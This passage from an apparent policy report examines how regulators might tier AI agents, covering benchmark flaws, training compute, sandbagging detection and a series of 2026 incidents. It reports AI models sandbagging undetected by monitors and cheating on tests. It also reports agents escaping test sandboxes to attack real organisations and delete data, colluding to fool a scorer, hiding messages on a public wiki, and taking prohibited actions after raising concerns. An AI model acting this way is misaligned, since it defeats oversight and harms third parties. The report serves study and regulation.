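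Agents' relative strengths also vary between scientific fields. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol beat one on Claude Opus 5 in biology and physics but lost by more than six points in chemistry and materials science. A threshold for help with chemical weapons therefore needs a chemistry test, because a general science score could overstate or understate an agent's ability in chemistry.

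Time horizons do not solve the problem, because they assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. This assumption holds reasonably well in coding and hacking, but it failed on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer.

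Tests can also become saturated, which means agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main hacking suite every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. AISI keeps that limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate time horizons. Its figures are therefore comparable between models but understate what the best ones can do. ExploitBench, a newer test of hacking skill, was not yet saturated in June 2026. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100%.

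Leaked answers make an agent look more capable than it is. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may look them up during the test. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. Leakage through training data is harder to catch, because the record of the run contains no download.

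### What outsiders could settle about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence for both.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval was three to 13 months, so the jump looks real even at the low end. Sceptics who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had often relied on nearly saturated benchmarks or on results from the earlier checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5.

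The model's ability to find software flaws was harder to assess, because models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark for it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, some of which were using the model to secure their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the effort, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

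The software library curl allowed one direct comparison, because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. This is fairly weak evidence, because a library checked so thoroughly may have few flaws left for any model to find. Epoch AI concluded that the gain on a fixed budget was unclear, though Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Someone would have to run older models over the same code with the same budget to settle the question. In June, a regulator with a separate threshold for each skill could have acted confidently on the model's ability to exploit flaws, but not on its ability to find them.

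### High scores and useful work

Benchmarks can also make agents look more useful than they are. On the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a human professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark launched less than a year earlier. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index.

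Automated grading can inflate scores further. The Remote Labor Index adjusted an automated judge until its results matched human judgments of older models, then tried it on newer ones. The automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, while human judges put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. The automated judge ranked the models correctly, but a rule that applied to agents with success rates above 15% would have wrongly included both.

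Poor performance at professional work is not a good reason to move an agent to a tier with lighter requirements. A client may reject a whole project over one serious fault, but an attacker may need only one attempt in twenty to succeed. A coding agent that writes mediocre software can still delete a database.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute avoids many of these problems because nobody has to run a test. It does track capability to some extent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the relationship as

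C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and k is how much capability rises each time compute grows by a given factor. The last term, b, stands for the training recipe. Among models with the same recipe, those with more compute are more capable. But developers keep finding better recipes, so b rises and a given level of capability takes less compute than before.

Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, are the clearest recent case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training techniques could replace roughly nine-tenths of the initial training compute without loss of performance. The estimate is rough and varies by benchmark, but if it is about right, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^25, and only the older one would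 cross the EU's threshold. GPT-5 itself probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so compute still matters.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition, against 85.7% for a model with 235 billion. It also reports that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. That figure seems to count only the distillation step and leave out the compute used to train the models it started from, so the true gap is much smaller. Regulators also have to decide what to count. Epoch AI points out that it is unclear whether a small model's total should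 include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and spending more computation when the model is in use. None of the legal regimes it surveyed attaches a duty to computation during use. A fixed threshold also becomes too strict for some models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so models can eventually cross a fixed threshold while being well behind the frontier. *Beyond Training* still considers compute a useful first screen, which seems right. Regulators can use it to decide which models to test first, but not to conclude that a model below the threshold is weak.

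### What retesting and safety margins can repair

The errors push in different directions and need different repairs:

| Source of error | Tier the agent tends to get | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation or a small token budget | Too light | Better tools and a larger budget in the test |
| Tools added after the test | Usually too light | A retest when the agent gains a new kind of tool |
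| Replaced model | Either | A retest of each new version |
| One overall score | Either | A separate threshold for each dangerous ability |
| Saturated test | Too light, if a higher tier lies beyond the test's reach | Harder tasks |
| Leaked answers | Too heavy | New, private tasks and no web access |
| Automated grading or unrealistic tasks | Too heavy | Human checks and real work |
| Training compute | Too light for efficient models, too heavy for inefficient ones | Tests of the models themselves |

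Retesting works best when a change triggers it, with a fixed schedule to catch changes nobody noticed. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the hacking horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models exceeded that trend. If a supplier always moved an agent to the latest frontier model, the agent's horizon would roughly double in five months and grow about sixfold in a year, so an annual test would be too infrequent. The refund agent could go longer between tests if its model stayed the same.

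A safety margin puts an agent in the heavier tier before its test result reaches the level regulators consider dangerous. If that level were a two-hour horizon and retests came every five months, applying the heavier duties from one hour would roughly cover the growth between tests. It would not make up for a small token budget, which cut the measured horizon of AISI's model to a sixth. A sixfold margin would start the heavier tier at 20 minutes and include many harmless agents, so it would be better to pay for a longer test.

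Margins are more useful when a good test gives an unclear answer. OpenAI used one in February 2026, when it applied its safeguards for "High" hacking capability to a new coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety document published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, so an ordinary customer may soon be able to afford a run that only a government can afford today. The budgets would therefore need regular revision.

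A regulator should treat an agent's score as a minimum until more attempts or tokens stop raising it. To challenge its classification, a company would have to show that the score had levelled off below the threshold, in a harness at least as good as the one its customers use. A longer test would never produce a lower score, because extra attempts or tokens can't reduce the number of tasks the agent has solved.

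## Sandbagging: models that score below their real ability

Longer tests and better tools reveal an agent's ability only if the agent makes full use of them. Suppose the coding agent solves the easy hacking tasks and deliberately fails the hard ones. Its score would level off below the threshold however many attempts it had, and it would appear to belong in the lighter tier.

Sandbagging is when a model scores below its real ability because it or its developer arranged the low score. Its modern study began with *AI Sandbagging*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in 2024. They showed that frontier models can underperform selectively when instructed to, as Cacioli notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). A deliberately low score looks the same as an honest one. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that testers have to measure sandbagging against the model's true capability,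 which they may not know.

### Four ways a model can end up holding back

A model may hold back on its own initiative. For example, it might have learned that developers restrict or retrain models with dangerous abilities, and fail a test to avoid this. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without explicit instruction. A model can only do this if it suspects a test, so testers can make it harder by using tasks that look like ordinary work and by not mentioning the consequences of a high score.

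Someone may also tell a model to underperform. The instruction could come from the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, or a stranger who plants text in a file the agent reads. The model needs no motive of its own, and it may perform at its full ability in another company's agent that lacks the instruction. This is the easiest case to deal with. The tester writes the instructions for the test, reads everything else that reaches the model, and logs all of it.

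A developer can instead train a model to underperform on tests, which leaves no instruction for testers to find. The developer also benefits commercially if its model is placed in a lighter tier, so it should not be the only tester. Regulators would need outside testers with deep access to the model, and penalties for deliberate concealment.

Finally, a developer can cause hidden underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. Training meant to stop a model from refusing requests may end the open refusals but leave the model giving bad answers without saying so. The developer may then report a low score in good faith. In that case, the developer should repair the training and test again. A fine would mostly discourage other developers from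 reporting such mistakes.

Open refusals also lower a model's score, but testers can see and count them. How testers score refusals can decide a model's tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.3% on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below the expert score of 80% that the company uses as a warning level. Counting refusals as correct answers raised Astra's score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a conservative upper bound, which is sensible because a determined user may find a way around a refusal.

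### What tests of frontier models have found

The clearest recent evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model read the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's.

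OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour in its live products did little better, even though it had access to the models' actions and answers as well as their reasoning. Its first layer caught almost none of the multiple-choice sandbagging by either model. On the software test, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when the instructions did not mention evasion, and 2.1% when they did. The company concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

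These experiments measure what Astra can do on request, and they are not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. In the multiple-choice test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning did not make it hide anything. The results matter mainly because they weaken a common reassurance, that monitoring found no sandbagging. OpenAI's monitors would have missed nearly all of Astra's sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging, and there may well have been none, but that finding is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it.

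Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model found a way to cheat, wavered between possible answers and, without being told to, submitted one that looked less suspicious. Its stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating, rather than to seem less capable, so this is a borderline case of sandbagging. But the model did choose its answer according to how a grader would see it. Anthropic found the pattern concerning and had not seen it in earlier models, though those models may simply have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

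Frontier models now often recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo cited this rate and the short testing period as reasons not to treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. The rate seems to depend on how artificial the test looks. In a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%.

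*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. The clear cases came mostly from scenarios that were extreme or that revealed the test, for example by telling the model it was being assessed for sandbagging.

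A model that recognises a test may not fail it on purpose, and could even try harder and score higher. The published rates also count only what models write down, and Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although leaked answers may have inflated Astra's figure. A model with this ability could perhaps also decide to fail a test without writing the decision down.

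AISI's later tests found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In May 2026, AISI had judged that existing oversight methods largely worked but relied partly on models' limited ability to game tests. Astra's results suggest that regulators should not count on that limit for much longer.

### The auditing game

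Monitors have to watch every run, so they may miss things that a dedicated investigation would find. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this with a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other had to work out which ones.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, performed much better when a hidden trigger was present, so the builders could prove they had the ability. Nobody can do this with an ordinary model suspected of sandbagging. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of them, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking tasks. The other three models did not sandbag, but the builders gave two of them odd behaviours to make them look suspicious.

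The investigators gave a probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model:

| Model | What it really was | Verdict after the first phase | Verdict after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25%, wrong | 96%, correct |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93%, correct | 49%, wrong |
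| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92%, wrong | 92%, wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91%, wrong | 49%, correct |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95%, wrong | 95%, wrong |

The percentages probably overstate how sure the investigators were, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could question the models and look inside them, but not train them. They classified one of the five correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They had read many transcripts, but Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Their expectations misled them about Yew, a copy of the small, honest model they had as a reference. Because Yew seemed larger, they expected more from it and took its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

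The investigators also tried a wide range of prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in a model's scores. This misled them further, because honest models often gained as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes when there was no obvious reason for the prompt to help.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception, were more promising. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The investigators did not fully trust the probes, so they discounted the best evidence they had against Cedar.

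In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained the suspected model on one example of a stronger model solving a test task correctly. They expected a model without the ability to learn little from a single example, while a model hiding the ability might start to use it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back the most. The investigators had now judged two of the five models correctly, still slightly fewer than they could expect by chance.

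Lack of time explains part of this poor result. The investigators never trained Yew, and they never trained any model on hacking, the only kind of task on which Oak sandbagged. A single hacking demonstration later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers, though nobody had shown this for Oak until after the game, when everyone knew the answers.

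But the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's hacking score rose by 35 points after training, but the hidden trigger raised it by only 13, so more than half of the gain from training was not recovered ability.

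The experiment was also too small to give a reliable detection rate. In an earlier, easier trial round, the investigators spent 40 person-hours on five simpler models, missed one of two sandbaggers and had no false positives. Across both rounds, one team investigated ten purpose-built models, and the two sandbaggers in the final game were built on the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Taylor and colleagues also trained their models directly to sandbag, so the game is better evidence about dishonest developers than about models that sandbag for their own reasons. A model that plans its underperformance might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training that brought out the hidden abilities of Cedar and Oak. All of the tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work, such as a coding agent's design for a new system.

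### Asking, comparing and looking inside

The simplest way to detect sandbagging is to ask the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the honest model underlying Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed to three of them. For example, it wrongly agreed that its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model in tests. This is close to what Cedar did, so a confession from Cedar would have been weak evidence. A smaller Llama model falsely confessed to six questions, while three honest models from other families confessed to none.

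Cacioli borrowed an idea from psychologists who assess people suspected of faking an impairment. On a test with two options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about half the answers right, so someone who does much worse probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. No model scored significantly below 10% in any of four subjects.

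Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third mostly chose options near the middle of the list, regardless of where the right answer was, so its score fell towards the guessing level but not below it. When Cacioli told the models to choose the least likely answer, accuracy fell as low as 2.4%, so at least some of them could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific enough. Larger models may respond differently. But a model can pass for a weaker one without scoring below the guessing level, so this method would mainly catch clumsy sandbagging.

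Another approach is to change what seems to be at stake. *Propensities Please* gave models ordinary data-analysis questions, with or without a note about a fictional test of dangerous abilities. The note said that a model with too many correct answers would have its ability to commit sabotage removed. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back. The comparison works even if nobody knows the model's full ability, provided the model does its best without the note. A model that recognised both versions as tests could hold back on both.

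Results like these may not last once somebody tries to beat the test. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a detector that catches a fixed case of sandbagging may miss one adapted to it.

Researchers have had more success recovering hidden abilities than detecting sandbagging. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) cite a 2024 experiment that restored locked abilities by training on demonstrations, and they looked for a way to do this without training. They built sandbagging versions of three small models, found the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished sandbagging from honest answers, and reset it at a single layer as the model ran. This recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The method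 failed on one other kind of lock, which needed a second technique based on the model's internal record of its password.

Niyigaba and colleagues used four larger open models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They chose the heads whose connections to related heads had weakened most during sandbagging. In all 16 combinations of model and selection method, switching off these heads recovered more ability than switching off random heads did on average. It lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

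Both methods start by comparing a model's activity when it is honest with its activity when it is sandbagging. The researchers could produce either state on demand because they had installed the sandbagging themselves. An investigator who does not know what triggers sandbagging in the model under test cannot make this comparison, so the methods are further from practical use than their recovery rates suggest.

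Training on a correct demonstration does not require anyone to know the trigger, but somebody has to supply the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues could take theirs from a much stronger model. The strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so a human expert would have to write the solution. That is manageable for a science question but expensive for a hacking task that takes a skilled person two days.

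### Why most flagged agents may be honest

Even a fairly good detector can mislead a regulator if sandbagging is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of agents sandbag and that a test flags 80% of those and 20% of honest agents. Out of 1,000 agents, 50 are sandbagging, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 honest agents. The share of flagged agents that are really sandbagging is then

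40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

so about five in every six flagged agents are honest. Nobody knows the true figures, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. The next table is also illustrative, and the test still flags 80% of sandbaggers in every row:

| Agents that sandbag | Honest agents the test flags | Flagged agents that are sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
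| 5% | 2% | 68% |
| 40% | 20% | 73% |

The last row has the same mix as the auditing game, where two models in five were sandbagging. A detector could do well in an experiment with that mix and still produce mostly false alarms among ordinary agents. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few sandbaggers. If the test caught every sandbagger but still flagged 20% of honest agents, the share in the first row would rise only from 17% to 21%.

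A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Even then, only about 46% of the agents flagged by both tests would be sandbagging. But the mistakes would probably be related. For example, Baobab's double negatives would set off the same probe every time.

A clean result also doesn't prove that an agent isn't sandbagging. In the original example, ten of the 770 agents that the test clears are sandbagging. A regulator could reasonably treat a cleared agent as honest for most purposes, but those ten would be in a lighter tier than they should be.

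Many agents also run on the same few models, which a count of individual agents doesn't show. If sandbagging comes from a model's training, it could affect thousands of agents at once, or none. Regulators should therefore investigate models before individual agents, and they can reasonably spend hundreds of hours on a model that so many companies use. Instructions to hold back can vary from one agent to the next, but a tester can find those by reading them.

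### What a regulator can ask for

A regulator using methods like these could rarely prove that a model or its developer had concealed an ability. But it can choose a tier without that proof, because the tier depends on what the agent can do, not on why it scored badly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, even though this training is an unreliable way to detect it.

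A rule could build on this by requiring a second test whenever a model scores below a threshold for a dangerous ability. A tester would train a copy of the model on one or a few correct demonstrations, then test the copy on new tasks of the same kind. The higher of the two scores would decide the tier. If training raised the coding agent's hacking score above the threshold, the agent would go into the heavier tier without anyone having to accuse its developer of wrongdoing.

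Some models that weren't sandbagging would also move up a tier. This is reasonably fair if customers can train the model themselves, because they can get the same improvement. It is less fair if only the developer can train it, or if the copy has memorised an answer. Testing the copy on new tasks mostly solves the memorisation problem, except in a game like noughts and crosses, where the same moves win every time.

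The training also has to match the ability being tested. Training on one test raised Cedar's scores on others, but Taylor and colleagues found that this does not work on a model like Oak, which holds back on only one kind of task. A regulator worried about hacking therefore needs hacking demonstrations, not just a general check for sandbagging.

All of this requires permission to train the model, which most outsiders lack. An auditor who can only read documents and send prompts is in a weaker position than the investigators in the first phase of the game, who could look inside the models. The small software company that rents a frontier model for its coding agent usually cannot grant more access than it has, so the duty to provide access would have to fall on the model's developer. Developers will worry about theft if they have to hand over a copy of the model. They could instead let the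 auditor choose the demonstrations and test tasks and run the training on the developer's computers.

Proof of concealment still matters for penalties, and it is more likely to come from records than from the model's behaviour. Training data and internal messages could show whether a developer hid an ability on purpose or tried to remove it and failed. A log of each official test, with the exact model version and every instruction, would show whether anyone told the model to underperform.

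Logs from ordinary use could help too. If the coding agent finds and exploits a flaw in a customer's system after failing much easier hacking tasks in its test, the developer should have to explain the low score. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the customer giving the agent better tools or a larger token budget, so the regulator should repeat the test under the customer's conditions before accusing anyone.

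## Whether capability or stakes better predicts harm

A capability trigger assumes that more capable agents do more harm, whereas a stakes trigger depends on somebody being able to recognise the dangerous actions in advance. Agents caused enough problems in real systems during 2026 to test both assumptions, but the evidence is patchy and comes mostly from a few companies.

### Frontier agents that reached real systems

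The best evidence for capability triggers comes from hacking tests at leading developers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models doing these exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products, as is normal in such tests.

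| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
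| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised it was not |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

A stakes label assigned before these tests would have been too low. An attack on an invented company on a sealed network can't hurt anyone, so a grader would reasonably have put the exercises in the lightest tier. A capability trigger would have put them in the heaviest tier, because all four models were at or near the frontier. A much weaker model with the same open connection would probably have failed to break into anything.

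Defenders of stakes triggers can reply that the graders would have been wrong about authority, which is easier to check than capability. Someone could have tested whether the machine could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a good reason to base a stakes label on what an agent can reach rather than what its developer intended. But computer security specialists made this mistake in environments built for dangerous experiments, and nobody noticed for months. An online retailer is unlikely to check its agent's limits more carefully.

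Other developers had similar failures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. No one would have expected an incident on that scale from looking at a single agent's permissions.

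Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet during tests and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an OpenAI agent also took unauthorised actions online in AISI's tests. A stakes label could have been right from the start in these tests, because the testers knew what the agents could reach.

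### Records that nobody had read

In most of these cases, the records existed long before anyone knew there had been an incident. Anthropic found its first three by searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of runs, and the fourth incident was discovered in August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates frontier models and is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident as serious.

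Anthropic discovered the fourth incident more than six months after it happened in January. By then, a company that kept its logs for only the six months that the EU's AI Act requires could have deleted the evidence.

OpenAI was slow to find some of its incidents. It published six cases in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. Four of these involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of the newly published cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

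An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, although posting on an old wiki would not usually be considered a high-stakes action.

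The records also had to be detailed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. It had revised that view by September, after its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence available to them and observed what they did next. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and regrets relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

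A basic log of times, tools and results would have shown that the models entered outside systems, but the researchers needed complete transcripts to work out why. The reasoning in those transcripts could also mislead an investigator. When Anthropic later ran new monitors over the transcripts, the ones that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

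### Similar ability, different behaviour

Capability did not reliably predict how badly Anthropic's own models behaved. Anthropic considers its internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but the research model behaved less badly. It tested whether the internet was real and eventually stopped its attack. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted.

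The models differed more clearly in simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to changes in training. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on the real internet.

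Gray Swan, an AI security company, has compared many more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeats each variant five times and averages the results across scenarios.

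| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

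The models at the top of the table are among the most capable on sale, and a model from Google's cheaper Flash line has the worst score. A rule that gave less capable models lighter duties would have given them to some of the agents that cheat most.

Developers train their models differently, and some put much more effort into discouraging cheating, so the table compares companies as much as levels of ability. It does not show that capability makes agents honest. OpenAI's two models are 0.3 percentage points apart, while Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Training can also make behaviour worse. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Isolating the effect of capability would require comparing models of different sizes that had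 the same training.

The exact order is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, though an error of that size could not explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than they would in real use. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

Cheating is only one way an agent can go wrong, and models rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The retailer's refund agent reads messages and photographs from strangers all day, so this resistance might matter more to the retailer than a low cheating rate.

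AISI ran a controlled test of whether five frontier models would cheat on its hacking evaluations. All five tried to, though nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope of the exercise or if the rules explicitly prohibited it. AISI used another model to read each run, and treats its figures as minimum rates because this monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and made exceptions for itself.

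AISI also warns that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if the rate stays the same, because stronger models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. This is a better argument for capability triggers than any claim that capable models misbehave more often.

### How often, and how badly

An agent's expected harm depends on how many actions it takes, how often they go wrong and how much each failure costs:

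expected harm = number of actions × chance of failure × average loss per failure

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a day and pays 2% of them wrongly, and the retailer loses an average of 150 euros on each error. The retailer would lose 30,000 euros a day. A stronger model that cut the error rate to 0.5% would reduce that loss to 7,500 euros. These figures are invented, but more capability could plausibly reduce harm in any job where most of the harm comes from unintentional errors.

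The agent's authority limits the worst case. With a limit of 2,000 euros a claim, the refund agent could wrongly pay out at most 20 million euros in a day. Lowering the limit to 500 euros would reduce this to 5 million with any model, as long as the limit held. Merlin Stein of AISI draws much the same distinction in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), arguing that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave and the agent's tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions.

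The hacking incidents show that this distinction does not always hold. Mythos 5 used its ability to obtain access that nobody had given it, so the tools it was assigned were a poor guide to what it could actually use. Capability seems to matter most when an agent can turn a small gap in its limits into much greater authority. If an agent stays within its permissions, those permissions better predict the damage it could do.

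### A database deleted in nine seconds

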